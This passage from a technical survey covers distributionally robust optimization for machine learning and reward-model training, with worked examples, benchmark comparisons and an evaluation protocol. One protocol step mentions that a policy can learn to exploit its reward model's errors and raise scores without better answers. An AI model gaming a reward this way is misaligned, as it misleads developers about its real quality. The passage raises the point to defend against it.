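A KL set requires $\sum_i q_i \log(n q_i) \le \rho$. To find the worst case, pick any $\gamma > 0$ and let $q^*_i$ be proportional to $e^{\ell_i/\gamma}$. Writing $u$ for the equal weights of ERM, the definition of KL divergence gives, for every choice of $q$,

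$$\sum_i q_i \ell_i = \gamma \log\Big(\frac1n \sum_i e^{\ell_i/\gamma}\Big) + \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, u) - \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q^*).$$

Inside the set, the middle term is at most $\gamma\rho$, and the last term can only lower the total. The worst-case loss is therefore no larger than the first term plus $\gamma\rho$, whatever the value of $\gamma$. The two are equal when $q = q^*$ and $\gamma$ is such that $q^*$ lies exactly at the radius, so

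$$\max_{\mathrm{KL}(q\|u) \le \rho} \sum_i q_i \ell_i = \min_{\gamma > 0} \Big\{ \gamma\rho + \gamma \log\Big(\frac1n \sum_i e^{\ell_i/\gamma}\Big) \Big\}.$$

The second term is a log-sum-exp, a smooth approximation of the maximum loss. Kuhn and colleagues credit the identity behind it to Donsker and Varadhan. The parameter $\gamma$ acts as a temperature. At $\gamma = 1$, which corresponds to a radius of about 0.31, the last example in the batch receives 62% of the weight and the loss is 1.40. At $\gamma = 0.1$, it receives nearly all the weight.

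Many implementations fix the temperature instead of the radius because this makes the weights easy to compute. With a fixed temperature, however, the method drifts toward ERM as the model fits its data. If every loss in the batch fell to a tenth of its value, the weight on the last example would drop to 28% with a fixed temperature of 1 but stay at 62% with a fixed radius.

| Set | Setting | Weights | Loss | Effective number of examples |
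|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.80 | 4.0 |
| Total variation | $\rho = 0.25$ | 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 1.25 | 2.7 |
| Chi-squared | $\rho = 0.25$ | 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.55 | 1.30 | 2.7 |
| CVaR | worst half | 0, 0, 0.50, 0.50 | 1.30 | 2.0 |
| KL | $\gamma = 1$ | 0.10, 0.13, 0.15, 0.62 | 1.40 | 2.3 |
| KL | $\gamma = 0.1$ | almost 0, 0, 0, 1 | 2.00 | 1.0 |

The last column is $1/\sum_i q_i^2$, which equals $n$ for equal weights and 1 when a single example has all the weight. All the sets favor the example with a loss of 2.0, whether it is hard or mislabeled.

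None of these methods can add a prompt that is absent from the data. The general definition of total variation allows unobserved examples, but the adversary would then choose the worst possible input, so most work uses a version restricted to the data. Similarly, reweighting can make a minority preference more common, but it cannot reverse a comparison on which every annotator in the data agreed.

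### Named groups

Group DRO limits the adversary in a different way. Every example in group $g$ gets the same weight, $w_g/n_g$, where $n_g$ is the group's size and the group weights $w_g$ sum to one. The training objective is

$$\min_\theta \max_w \sum_g w_g L_g(\theta),$$

where $L_g$ is the average loss in the group. The claim is that the mix of groups may change without limit while each group stays as it was in training. Suppose the losses of 0.2 and 2.0 in the batch belong to one group and those of 0.4 and 0.6 to another. The group averages are 1.1 and 0.5, so the worst-case loss is 1.1. The easy example gains as much weight as the hard one because the adversary cannot separate them.

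This restriction makes group DRO less sensitive to individual outliers, but it also means that group DRO does not account for shifts inside a group or for groups that nobody named. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (Konti, Shen and colleagues, 2025) addresses shifts inside groups by placing a Wasserstein set around each group and letting the adversary choose both the mix of groups and the distribution within each group. The developer must then choose a radius for every group.

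Group DRO has no radius, but a developer can limit the group weights. In the earlier example of users who disagree about short answers, group B supplies 10% of the comparisons. If its share will plausibly stay below 30%, capping $w_B$ at 0.3 gives a prediction of $p = 0.65$, compared with 0.5 without the cap. Group B's loss falls from 1.06 under ERM to 0.86, while group A's rises only from 0.51 to 0.55.

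### Moving the examples

A Wasserstein set can include distributions with inputs that are absent from the training data. The $p$-Wasserstein distance between two distributions is $\left(\min \mathbb{E}\,\|z - z'\|^p\right)^{1/p}$, where the minimum is over all ways of turning one distribution into the other by moving probability from points $z$ to points $z'$, and the expectation is over the probability moved. Using this set assumes that future inputs will resemble training inputs, as measured by the chosen distance.

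Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, start from the dual form

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \Big\{ \lambda \rho^p + \frac1n \sum_i \sup_z \big[ \ell(z) - \lambda \|z - z_i\|^p \big] \Big\}.$$

For each training example $z_i$, the adversary looks for a nearby input with a higher loss, subject to a penalty on distance weighted by $\lambda$. Neural networks have no simple formula for the best such input, so Konti and colleagues fix $\lambda$ and take several gradient steps on the input before each model update. Each gradient step adds to the computation required for training.

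For small radii, a simpler form is available. With $p = 2$, suppose the adversary moves example $i$ by $\delta_i$. The loss changes by approximately $g_i \cdot \delta_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, not the parameters. The average of $\|\delta_i\|^2$ can be at most $\rho^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the adversary does best when each move is proportional to $g_i$, which gives

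$$\text{worst-case loss} \approx \frac1n \sum_i \ell(z_i) + \rho\, \Big( \frac1n \sum_i \|\nabla_z \ell(z_i)\|^2 \Big)^{1/2}.$$

Gao and colleagues proved that, for smooth losses, the error in this approximation shrinks faster than the radius. Small-radius Wasserstein DRO is therefore approximately ERM with a penalty on how sharply the loss changes with the input. For $p = 1$, the penalty depends on the steepest slope of the loss instead of an average, as *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) also describes.

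The penalty and reweighting can emphasize quite different examples. Suppose the gradients in the four-loss batch have lengths 5, 1, 1 and 3. Their root mean square is 3, so a radius of 0.1 raises the loss from 0.8 to about 1.1. The adversary moves the first example furthest, by 0.17, because a small change in its input would raise the loss most. That example has the lowest loss, so reweighting would give it less weight than ERM does.

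For linear models, the connection to regularization is exact at any radius $\rho$. When developers train only the last layer of a reward model, with weights $\beta$, let $v_i$ be the difference between the features of the preferred and rejected answers. If the adversary can move $v_i$ but cannot change which answer won, 1-Wasserstein DRO with the logistic loss equals ERM plus $\rho\|\beta\|$ when lengths are Euclidean. At $\beta = 0$, the gradient of the average loss is minus half the average of the $v_i$, so once $\rho$ reaches half the length of that average, the best choice is $\beta = 0$ and the reward model gives every answer the same score.

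The practical difficulty is choosing a suitable distance between texts. Text is discrete, so the adversary usually moves the numerical vectors that represent it and can end up at a point that matches no actual sentence. Two requests can also have similar vectors and opposite implications, like the earlier questions about shooting a photo and shooting a person. If the distance between them is small, training will push a safety-tuned model to answer them alike. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) lists a badly specified distance among the choices that can make such methods fail. But it also notes that transport distances remain informative when two distributions barely overlap, while KL does not.

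Changing the radius cannot correct for a poorly chosen distance. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (Chen, Shi and Soh, 2026) gives an example in which the developer estimates a distribution from 40 samples and places a Wasserstein set around the estimate. The true distribution lies at a squared distance of 0.03396 from the estimate, and a misleading one lies at 0.03329, so any set large enough to include the true distribution also includes the misleading one. A different distance, which compares the spacing between points, separated the two. The example is artificial, but the same problem arises whenever harmless-looking nonsense is closer to the training prompts than the real questions users will ask next year.

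Wasserstein sets also need a rule for how far apart different preference labels are. Gao and colleagues' result for classifiers makes this distance infinite, which rules out preference shift. A developer can set a finite distance, but robust training is then no longer exactly equivalent to adding a weight penalty. Dong lists both Wasserstein and KL sets for robust DPO, but the KL version covers changed preferences only where the data already contain disagreement.

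### Setting the radius from noise, from a forecast or by tuning

One approach is to choose a radius that covers sampling noise. By the mean-plus-variance formula, a chi-squared set adds $\sqrt{2\rho \times \text{variance}}$ to the mean loss, while the usual one-sided 95% upper bound adds $1.645\sqrt{\text{variance}/n}$. These amounts are equal when $\rho \approx 1.35/n$. Kuhn and colleagues report that a radius proportional to $1/n$ gives the tightest valid confidence bound in large samples for KL sets with the two distributions in reverse order, and that similar results hold for other divergences. With 100,000 comparisons, a radius of $1.35/n$ changes the weights by about 0.5% on average. A set this small is useful for stating a confidence bound but offers almost no protection against a change in users.

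Developers who want protection against a shift should instead estimate its size, for example by comparing the topics of requests in successive months. If a group may grow from 10% to 20% of requests but otherwise stay the same, it is easy to compute the smallest size at which each family includes the shifted distribution.

| Set | Setting needed | Loss on the four-example batch | Largest weight on one of 100,000 examples |
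|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | $\rho = 0.10$ | 0.98 | 10% |
| KL | $\rho = 0.044$ | 1.02 | 0.8% |
| Chi-squared | $\rho = 0.056$ | 1.04 | 0.1% |
| CVaR | worst 50% | 1.30 | 0.002% |

The chi-squared radius is about 4,000 times the radius that covers sampling noise. The table also shows that radii for different sets are not comparable and that no set is the most cautious in every respect. CVaR gives the highest loss on the batch because it lets the adversary discard half the data, but its maximum weight on any one example is by far the lowest. KL and chi-squared sets lie between these extremes, so they are reasonable defaults when the developer can estimate the size of a shift but cannot name the groups.

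Even a radius of the right size admits many shifts other than the expected one, so developers should check it on validation data that contain the expected shift. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) trained models with CVaR on Waterbirds and CelebA without group labels. When they chose the settings by average validation accuracy, worst-group test accuracy was 62.0% on Waterbirds and 36.1% on CelebA, compared with 75.9% and 64.4% when they chose by worst-group validation accuracy. ERM tuned for worst-group accuracy reached 72.6% and 47.2%, so CVaR had a clear advantage on CelebA but only a small one on Waterbirds. Tuning for average accuracy also tended to select weaker regularization and longer training, so the radius does not account for the whole difference between the two ways of tuning.

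The size of the smallest group was a poor guide to the best CVaR fraction. On Waterbirds, that group makes up about 1% of the data, but the best fraction was 20%. Only 1% to 10% of the examples that CVaR emphasized came from that group, and the set of emphasized examples changed throughout training. Liu and colleagues conclude that CVaR may be too conservative because the highest losses often come from other groups.

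The validation set with group labels can be small. Liu and colleagues' method trains an ERM model briefly, then trains again with the misclassified examples repeated. On Waterbirds, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.9% when they tuned it on 119 labeled validation images and 86.7% when they used the full validation set, which is ten times larger. Labeling a few hundred comparisons by group is therefore sensible even for a developer who cannot label the training set.

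### Worst-case weights inside a minibatch

Large models train on small batches, and most implementations compute the adversary's weights within each batch. For ERM, the average gradient over random batches equals the gradient over the full dataset. This is not true for DRO, because the hardest examples in a batch are usually not the hardest in the dataset.

Suppose a large dataset contains the losses 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 2.0 in equal proportions. CVaR over the worst half is 1.30. When it is computed on random batches of four, it averages 1.22, and on batches of two it averages 1.15. In a batch of one, the only example gets all the weight, so CVaR averages 0.80 and the method is ERM. A developer who trains with one example per device and computes the weights separately on each device is therefore running ERM. Collecting the losses from all devices before computing the weights avoids this.

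Levy and colleagues proved that, on average, the batch value never exceeds the full robust loss. For CVaR, the shortfall is at most on the order of $B/\sqrt{\alpha m}$, where $B$ is the largest possible loss, $\alpha$ is the fraction being guarded against, and $m$ is the batch size. Keeping the same guarantee with $\alpha$ one quarter as large therefore requires a batch four times as large. In their experiments with linear image classifiers, the shortfall was negligible even at a batch size of 10.

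That result may not carry over to very small fractions. Once $\alpha$ is below $1/m$, the method puts all the weight on the hardest example in the batch, and lowering $\alpha$ further changes nothing. With a batch of eight, training on the worst 10% is therefore the same as training on the worst 1%. Divergence sets have a similar limit. For a broad class of them, *Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory* (2023) identifies a threshold radius beyond which the worst-case distribution puts all its weight on the highest losses. If the adversary can only reweight $m$ examples, a KL radius of $\log m$ is enough to reach this limit. That is 1.39 for a batch of four but 11.5 for a dataset of 100,000, so a radius that is moderate for the dataset can be extreme for the batch.

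Training the CVaR threshold $\eta$ as an extra parameter avoids the bias by turning the objective into an ordinary average. For a KL set with a fixed temperature $\gamma$, minimizing the average of $e^{\ell/\gamma}$ does the same. But at $\gamma = 0.1$, a loss of 2.0 contributes about 485 million to that average and a loss of 0.2 contributes about 7, so rare high-loss examples produce enormous gradients. Levy and colleagues also tested an estimator that combines batches of random sizes to remove nearly all the bias, but its gradients were so variable that a well-tuned minibatch method worked better in practice. For most developers, using a larger batch is a simpler way to reduce the bias.

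### Signs of too large a radius

A large radius concentrates training on fewer examples, so results should vary more between random seeds. At a chi-squared radius of $\rho$, the effective number of examples can fall to $n/(1+2\rho)$, and CVaR uses only $\alpha n$. Levy and colleagues' bound on the variance of the CVaR gradient is proportional to $1/(\alpha m)$, so it also grows as $\alpha$ shrinks. They do not measure variation between seeds, so developers should measure it by training with several seeds at each radius. If the spread between seeds grows faster than the worst-case improvement, a single good run is weak evidence for that radius.

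A clearer warning is held-out loss that is higher than ERM's in every group and on every shifted validation set. A useful radius lowers the loss on the expected shift, though it usually raises it elsewhere. If the loss is higher everywhere, the adversary is probably choosing distributions that none of the held-out data resembles, and the developer should reduce the radius or change the kind of uncertainty set.

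The third sign is that scores bunch together, as in the linear reward model that ends up with $\beta = 0$. In a reward model, the gaps between answers shrink and the loss on every group approaches 0.693. Smaller gaps alone may only have the same effect as a larger KL penalty in RLHF, as in the earlier KL example. A practitioner can check whether only the scale has changed by multiplying the scores by the constant that minimizes the validation loss. If the loss returns to ERM's level, the radius changed little more than the scale. If pairwise accuracy has also fallen, the model has lost information about which answers people prefer, and rescaling cannot restore it.

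## Setting up a comparison that plain training could win

Even a well-chosen ambiguity set may be unnecessary, because plain training can often protect the worst group. Developers can tune ERM for worst-group performance, balance the training data, train a second model with extra weight on the first one's mistakes, retrain only the last layer, or collect more data from the weak group. A robust method should beat all of these before anyone credits its gains to its objective. Most of the evidence on these baselines comes from image and text classification between 2020 and 2022, with models far smaller than current language models, but it still shows how much a reported gain can depend on the baseline.

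### Shifts outside the training groups

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ERM with eight algorithms for domain generalization, where a model must handle a kind of data absent from its training set, such as cartoons after training on photographs. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran the comparison on DomainBed, their testbed of seven image datasets. They held out one domain at a time, gave every algorithm 20 random hyperparameter settings, and repeated the whole study three times with fresh random choices, training 45,900 networks in total. No algorithm beat ERM's average accuracy by more than one percentage point.

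When the validation data came from the training domains, ERM averaged 67.0% on the hidden domains and group DRO averaged 65.5%. Most of that gap comes from DomainNet, where group DRO trailed by 7.5 points. On the other six datasets, ERM averaged 71.3% and group DRO 70.9%, so group DRO usually made little difference. This is unsurprising, since the hidden domain lies outside group DRO's ambiguity set.

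*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2020) tested shifts that occur in practice, such as new hospitals, cameras and users. Group DRO scored below ERM on nine of its ten datasets, though some differences were within the noise. The exception was CivilComments, where group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%. In this dataset, a model labels online comments as toxic or not, and the groups depend on which demographic identities a comment mentions. CivilComments is also the only one of the ten whose shift is purely a change in the mix of training groups, as group DRO assumes.

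Even this gain may come largely from sampling the groups more evenly. Two algorithms designed for other kinds of distribution shift reached 65.6% and 66.3% on CivilComments, and Koh and colleagues attribute the algorithms' gains to an implementation that happened to sample the minority groups more often.

Koh and colleagues also tested the effect of better data. On four of the benchmark's datasets, they replaced part of the training set with labeled examples from the target distribution, keeping its size about the same. For satellite images, ERM's accuracy on the worst region rose from 32.3% to 48.6%, while group DRO without the new data scored 30.8%. Developers can't always get such data before deployment. But if a reward model does badly on medical questions, collecting a few thousand medical comparisons is an obvious alternative to changing the objective, and money spent on labeling groups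 for DRO could pay for some of them.

### Balanced data and better tuning

When the worst group is already in the training data, the simplest remedy is to balance the groups. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tested two ways to do this. One samples every group equally often, and the other discards examples until every group is the size of the smallest. They gave each method 50 random hyperparameter settings, ran each setting five times, and chose the settings and the stopping point by worst-group validation accuracy.

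Averaged over four datasets, worst-group accuracy was 73.5% for ERM, 78.4% for equal sampling, 78.8% for discarding data and 80.5% for group DRO. Group DRO's lead over discarding comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, discarding averaged 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%.

The table compares these results with those of Sagawa and colleagues, who used the best settings they found for each method. Each number is group DRO's lead in worst-group accuracy, in points. The last column uses the better of the two balancing methods on each dataset, which slightly favors balancing.

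| Dataset | Lead over ERM, Sagawa and colleagues | Lead over ERM, Idrissi and colleagues | Lead over balanced ERM, Idrissi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 27.7 | 1.6 | −2.0 |
| CelebA | 41.1 | 7.2 | 1.3 |
| MultiNLI | 11.3 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| CivilComments | not tested | 8.6 | −2.1 |

On CelebA, group DRO's lead over ERM shrank by 34 points, 32 of them because ERM did better. Group DRO also did somewhat worse than in the earlier study, particularly on Waterbirds, perhaps because Idrissi and colleagues fixed its step size instead of tuning it. Even so, most of its original advantage on the two image datasets disappeared when ERM was given a thorough hyperparameter search that selected for worst-group accuracy.

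Discarding data to balance the groups works even when few examples remain. The balanced Waterbirds set has 224 images, 56 from each of four groups, and training on it gave a worst-group accuracy of 89.1%. Unlike reweighting, discarding can change even a model that fits all its training data, because it removes examples that could have determined the solution. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that, for linear classifiers, balancing groups this way lowers worst-group error when the data have heavy tails.

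MultiNLI is an important exception because its misleading cue, a negation word in the second sentence, appears in only about 7% of the examples. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic for such a mild shortcut, because the harm from discarding data outweighs the benefit. Group DRO can give the weak groups only as much weight as they need. Preference data with a small weak group and a mild shortcut may resemble MultiNLI more than Waterbirds, so balancing is a necessary baseline but may not perform best.

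Just Train Twice, a method from Liu and colleagues, approximately balances groups without needing group labels in the training set. On Waterbirds, the smallest group makes up 1.2% of the data but 19% of the first model's mistakes, which are repeated in the second model's training data. When Liu and colleagues swapped each of these mistakes for a random example from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. The method therefore seems to work mainly by changing the mix of groups, not by finding especially informative examples.

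They reported an average gain of 16.2 points over ERM. In the study by Idrissi and colleagues, the same method beat ERM by only 0.6 points on average and did worse on CelebA. Some papers on robust methods still omit these baselines. For example, Konti and colleagues compared their method with ERM, Wasserstein DRO and group DRO, but not with ERM on balanced data.

### Retraining the last layer

An option that takes less compute is to keep the ERM model and retrain only its final linear layer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that ERM models often learn the right features but give them too little weight. Their Waterbirds model had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test images. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain gray, the same model reached 93.7% without retraining, so it could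 recognize the birds.

Their method fits a new last layer to a small held-out set with equal numbers of examples from each group. They repeated this on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights. They tuned only the strength of an L1 penalty. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
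| Last-layer retraining | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

Group DRO needs group labels for the whole training set, while last-layer retraining needs them only for the held-out validation set. But last-layer retraining trains on the validation examples, which group DRO uses only for tuning. A fair test would add those examples to group DRO's training data.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, varied the group balance of the training and held-out sets separately to find the source of the gains. Retraining improved substantially on ERM only when the held-out set was better balanced. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, its worst-group accuracy correlated above 0.9 with that of ERM trained at the same balance. So the benefit comes mostly from balanced data, which the last layer can use with little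 compute.

The ranking against group DRO is unsettled. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that group DRO generally corrected shortcuts better when both methods had the same number of minority examples.

In a reward model, the last layer turns the network's features into a score, so developers can refit it on a few hundred balanced comparisons in minutes. A DPO policy has no separate scoring layer, so this baseline does not carry over as directly.

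### Choosing settings and checkpoints

Every method here depends on how the developer chooses among trained models. Liu and colleagues found that tuning for average accuracy, which had also hurt CVaR, lowered Just Train Twice's accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group from 86.7% to 62.5%. Idrissi and colleagues found that choosing models by average accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method.

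Tuning the two methods by different rules can create most of an apparent gain. ERM's worst-group accuracy fell from 73.5% to 57.9% when the model was chosen by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy. A researcher who tuned group DRO for the worst group and ERM for the average would therefore report 80.5% against 57.9%, a lead of 22.6 points. The lead under a common rule is 7.0 points, so more than two-thirds of the apparent gain would come from the difference in rules.

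Using different selection rules for different algorithms can even reverse their ranking. In DomainBed, ERM beat group DRO under all three selection rules tested, but group DRO tuned on the test domain scored 68.4%, while ERM tuned on the training domains scored 67.0%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend specifying a selection method for every algorithm and labeling any result that relied on the test domain.

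The number of trials also matters. Suppose the true quality of the settings in a search is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of 50 settings is then expected to be 6.7 points above the mean, and the best of five only 3.5 points above it. Searching 50 settings for DRO and five for ERM therefore gives DRO an advantage of about 3 points. DRO also adds hyperparameters such as the radius, so the search should vary these together with the learning rate and regularization within the same total budget.

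### Newer evidence from language models

In *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training*, Zang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested a practical form of group DRO on language models. Each training batch comes from a single data source, such as code or multilingual text. Their sampler adds a bonus to the recent loss of sources it has not visited lately, then picks the source with the highest total. They compared it with uniform sampling of the sources, which is already a form of balancing. In DPO, the adaptive sampler took 21.94 seconds per step and uniform sampling took 21.90, a negligible difference.

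The experiments covered six main settings, two each for supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO, with models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The adaptive sampler raised accuracy on the worst source in all six, by 1.4 to 7.0 points, while average accuracy rose in three and fell slightly in the other three. Every run was evaluated at its final checkpoint, which rules out a gain from choosing favorable checkpoints.

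Most of the individual gains are uncertain. In one DPO setting, three runs gave an improvement of 2.57 ± 1.04 points. If the second number is a standard deviation, the t-statistic is 4.28, just short of the 4.30 needed for significance at the 5% level. The largest gain, 7.0 points on a set of commonsense questions, may come from very few examples. The worst-source accuracies for all four samplers in that setting are multiples of 1/86, as they would be if the source had 86 test questions. If so, the gain amounts to six questions.

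The worst source's gains in all six settings are more persuasive. If the sampler had no effect, this would happen about once in 64 tries, although settings that share test data are not fully independent. Adaptive sampling therefore probably helps the worst source, by an amount closer to 2 or 3 points than to the double-digit gains of the early image experiments.

*STaR-DRO* (2026) tests a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using group DRO with weights that carry over between steps and have an upper limit. This method lowered validation loss in all nine groups relative to ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and by an average of 34.4% relative to standard DRO. A lower loss in every group also means a lower average loss, which ERM targets. This gain may reflect better regularization, so more careful tuning of ERM might recover some of it.

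The choice of loss can also affect the results. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and KTO, which learns from single answers labeled good or bad. They varied the share of misleading examples from 10% to 90%, and no method was best on every task. Comparing robust DPO with supervised fine-tuning would change both the loss and whether training is robust, so the baseline should be ordinary DPO.

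Reporting only the worst group's results can hide worse performance on other groups. *CTC-DRO* (2025) measured this in speech recognition. With equal amounts of data per language, group DRO's character error rate on the best-recognized language was 6.6%, compared with 3.0% for the baseline. With unequal amounts, the difference was not significant.

### How many test examples are enough

Suppose a developer wants to detect a difference of 5 points between two models with accuracies near 70%. To have an 80% chance of finding it at the 5% significance level, the usual approximation requires

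$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2} = \frac{16 \times 0.7 \times 0.3}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}340$$

independent examples for each model. Here, $p$ is the accuracy, $d$ is the difference, and 16 is a rounded value of $2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2$. The requirement applies to the group in question, so if that group supplies 10% of a random test set, the whole set needs about 13,400 examples. Several comparisons from the same prompt or annotator do not count as independent.

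Testing both models on the same examples reduces the number needed, because only examples that exactly one model gets right affect the difference. If these make up 15% of the group, about 460 examples from the group are enough. More training seeds cannot replace test examples, because they average out the randomness of training but not the sampling error of the test set they share.

The lowest group score has a further problem. Suppose ten groups have 100 test examples each and the model's true accuracy is 70% in all of them. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/100}$, or 4.6 points. The lowest of ten normally distributed values lies on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so the expected worst-group accuracy is

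$$70 - 1.54 \times 4.6 \approx 63\%.$$

The best group is expected to score about 77%, so the results would show a 14-point gap between groups on which the model performs equally well. The gap grows when groups are smaller or more numerous. A developer can avoid this bias by identifying the worst group on validation data and measuring that group on test data.

Choosing the model by its worst-group score adds an opposite, upward bias. If 20 equally good checkpoints had independent measurement errors, the highest worst-group score would average about 67.5%, 4.5 points above the typical one. Checkpoints tested on the same examples have correlated errors, so the real effect is smaller, but it is still a reason to keep a separate test set for the final comparison.

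### A protocol for the comparison

1. Name the shift in advance. Write down which groups, prompts or preferences will change, and fix the group definitions before training. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) found that some ways of dividing the same data made group DRO and resampling help the worst group, while others made them hurt it.

2. Train strong baselines with the same loss and starting model. Include tuned ERM and ERM on balanced data. For reward models, add last-layer retraining. If group labels are scarce, add Just Train Twice, and if the budget allows new data, add ERM with more examples from the weak group.

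3. Match the tuning. Give every method the same number of trials, the same validation data and the same rule for choosing settings and checkpoints. If the aim is worst-group performance, choose every model by it, including ERM.

4. Use several seeds, preferably at least five, and give the spread as well as the mean. Run ERM and DRO with the same seeds and data splits so that you can compare them in pairs.

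5. Report the average, the worst group and every other group, with the number of test examples in each. Before looking at the test results, decide how much average performance you would give up for a better worst group.

6. Evaluate with a judge that played no part in training or model selection. A policy can learn to exploit the errors of the reward model that trained it, so that model's scores can rise without better answers. Human raters or a reward model built from separate data provide a more independent test.

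## Training reward models

Reward modeling resembles the classification experiments above more than any other stage of alignment training does. A reward model learns from a fixed set of labeled comparisons, and developers can check its choices against held-out labels. Researchers have tested divergence-based DRO on reward models and have also tried several ways of changing the data instead.

### A robust update for each batch

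Mandal and colleagues change one part of ordinary reward-model training, the weights inside each batch.

1. Draw a batch of $n$ comparisons and compute the logistic loss $\ell_i$ of each.

2. Find the weights $q_i$ that make the weighted batch loss $\sum_i q_i \ell_i$ as large as possible within a total variation radius $\rho$.

3. Hold these weights fixed and compute the weighted gradient $\sum_i q_i \nabla \ell_i$.

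4. Take a gradient step and draw the next batch.

The second step uses a general-purpose convex solver, but sorting the losses gives the same answer, since the adversary only moves weight from the lowest losses to the highest. Training used one machine with eight GPUs and 16 comparisons per GPU. If the code solves for the weights on each GPU separately, the radius limits how far the weights can shift within each group of 16 comparisons.

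| Radius | Weight on the hardest comparison | Comparisons with no weight | Effective number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 6% | 0 | 16.0 |
| 0.1 | 16% | 1 | 12.9 |
| 0.2 | 26% | 3 | 8.7 |
| 0.4 | 46% | 6 | 4.1 |
| 1.0 | 100% | 15 | 1.0 |

Batching makes the method much less extreme than its definition, because it gives extra weight to the hardest of every 16 comparisons instead of the hardest in the whole dataset. That comparison may still be mislabeled. If 10% of the labels are wrong, 81% of batches contain at least one wrong label.

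The convergence theorem covers reward models that are linear in fixed features. Its guarantee requires about four times as many steps and batches about four times as large to halve the remaining error. The experiments used neural networks and small batches, so the theorem does not guarantee their results.

### Results on RewardBench

The main experiment trained Gemma-2B, a small instruction-tuned model from Google, for two passes over 400,000 comparisons from the Unified-Feedback collection. The table gives percent accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers in four categories. The first five result columns are means over five runs, with standard errors for reasoning and the average. The last two columns come from a single run of the same setup. That run's reasoning score weights math and code equally, as RewardBench does.

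| Radius | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average | Reasoning, single run | Average, single run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 96.5 | 45.0 | 81.0 | 66.8 ± 1.8 | 72.3 ± 0.4 | 65.3 | 71.7 |
| 0.1 | 96.6 | 44.3 | 80.8 | 68.9 ± 0.3 | 72.7 ± 0.1 | 68.4 | 72.7 |
| 0.2 | 97.1 | 42.5 | 80.9 | 71.4 ± 1.6 | 72.9 ± 0.5 | 72.8 | 73.3 |
| 0.4 | 87.2 | 33.5 | 71.2 | 52.1 ± 7.3 | 61.0 ± 4.0 | 76.6 | 74.6 |
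| 0.6 | 82.3 | 33.6 | 58.2 | 50.5 ± 5.6 | 56.2 ± 4.6 | 69.0 | 71.8 |
| 0.8 | 75.4 | 37.3 | 56.5 | 47.4 ± 7.7 | 54.1 ± 5.3 | 74.4 | 73.3 |
| 1.0 | 60.6 | 32.3 | 48.2 | 44.7 ± 10.9 | 46.4 ± 8.7 | 76.4 | 73.4 |

At the best radius, 0.2, DRO's average score is 0.6 points higher than ERM's, a difference of about one standard error. Reasoning improves by 4.6 points, or 1.9 standard errors, so that gain is plausible but not certain. The clearest change is a 2.5-point drop in accuracy on hard chat, about 3.5 standard errors. Safety does not change. The comparison also favors DRO, because it had six attempts and ERM had one, and the best radius was chosen by its score on the test itself. Nobody tuned either method's other settings.

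The reasoning gain comes from the math comparisons, where accuracy is unstable. In the single run, accuracy on code stays between 81% and 84% at every radius, while accuracy on math starts at 47.7%, about chance, and then moves to 55.5%, 61.7%, 71.1%, 55.3%, 66.2% and 70.9% as the radius grows. Because math accuracy varies this much, the gain is weak evidence that the model learned anything about mathematics from robust training.

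The single run and the five-run means agree up to a radius of 0.2 and differ beyond it. At 1.0, the single run averages 73.4% and the five runs average 46.4%, worse than guessing. A standard error of 8.7 over five runs implies a standard deviation of about 19 points between runs, so some runs must have gone well while others failed. The single run is also 1.4 to 1.6 standard deviations above the mean at all four large radii. Chance alone would rarely produce four such results in a row unless the runs shared a random seed, so the two sets of runs may also have differed in some other way. Either way, a developer who tried each radius once could have chosen 0.4, the best radius in the single run, and found that most repetitions did far worse.

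In the same single runs, DRO showed little benefit under the kind of shift it is designed to handle. On two comparison sets from outside the training data, HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench, ERM scored 83.3% and 72.7%, while DRO with a radius of 0.2 scored 82.4% and 72.9%. DRO did slightly better with a radius of 0.1, scoring 83.3% and 73.6%.

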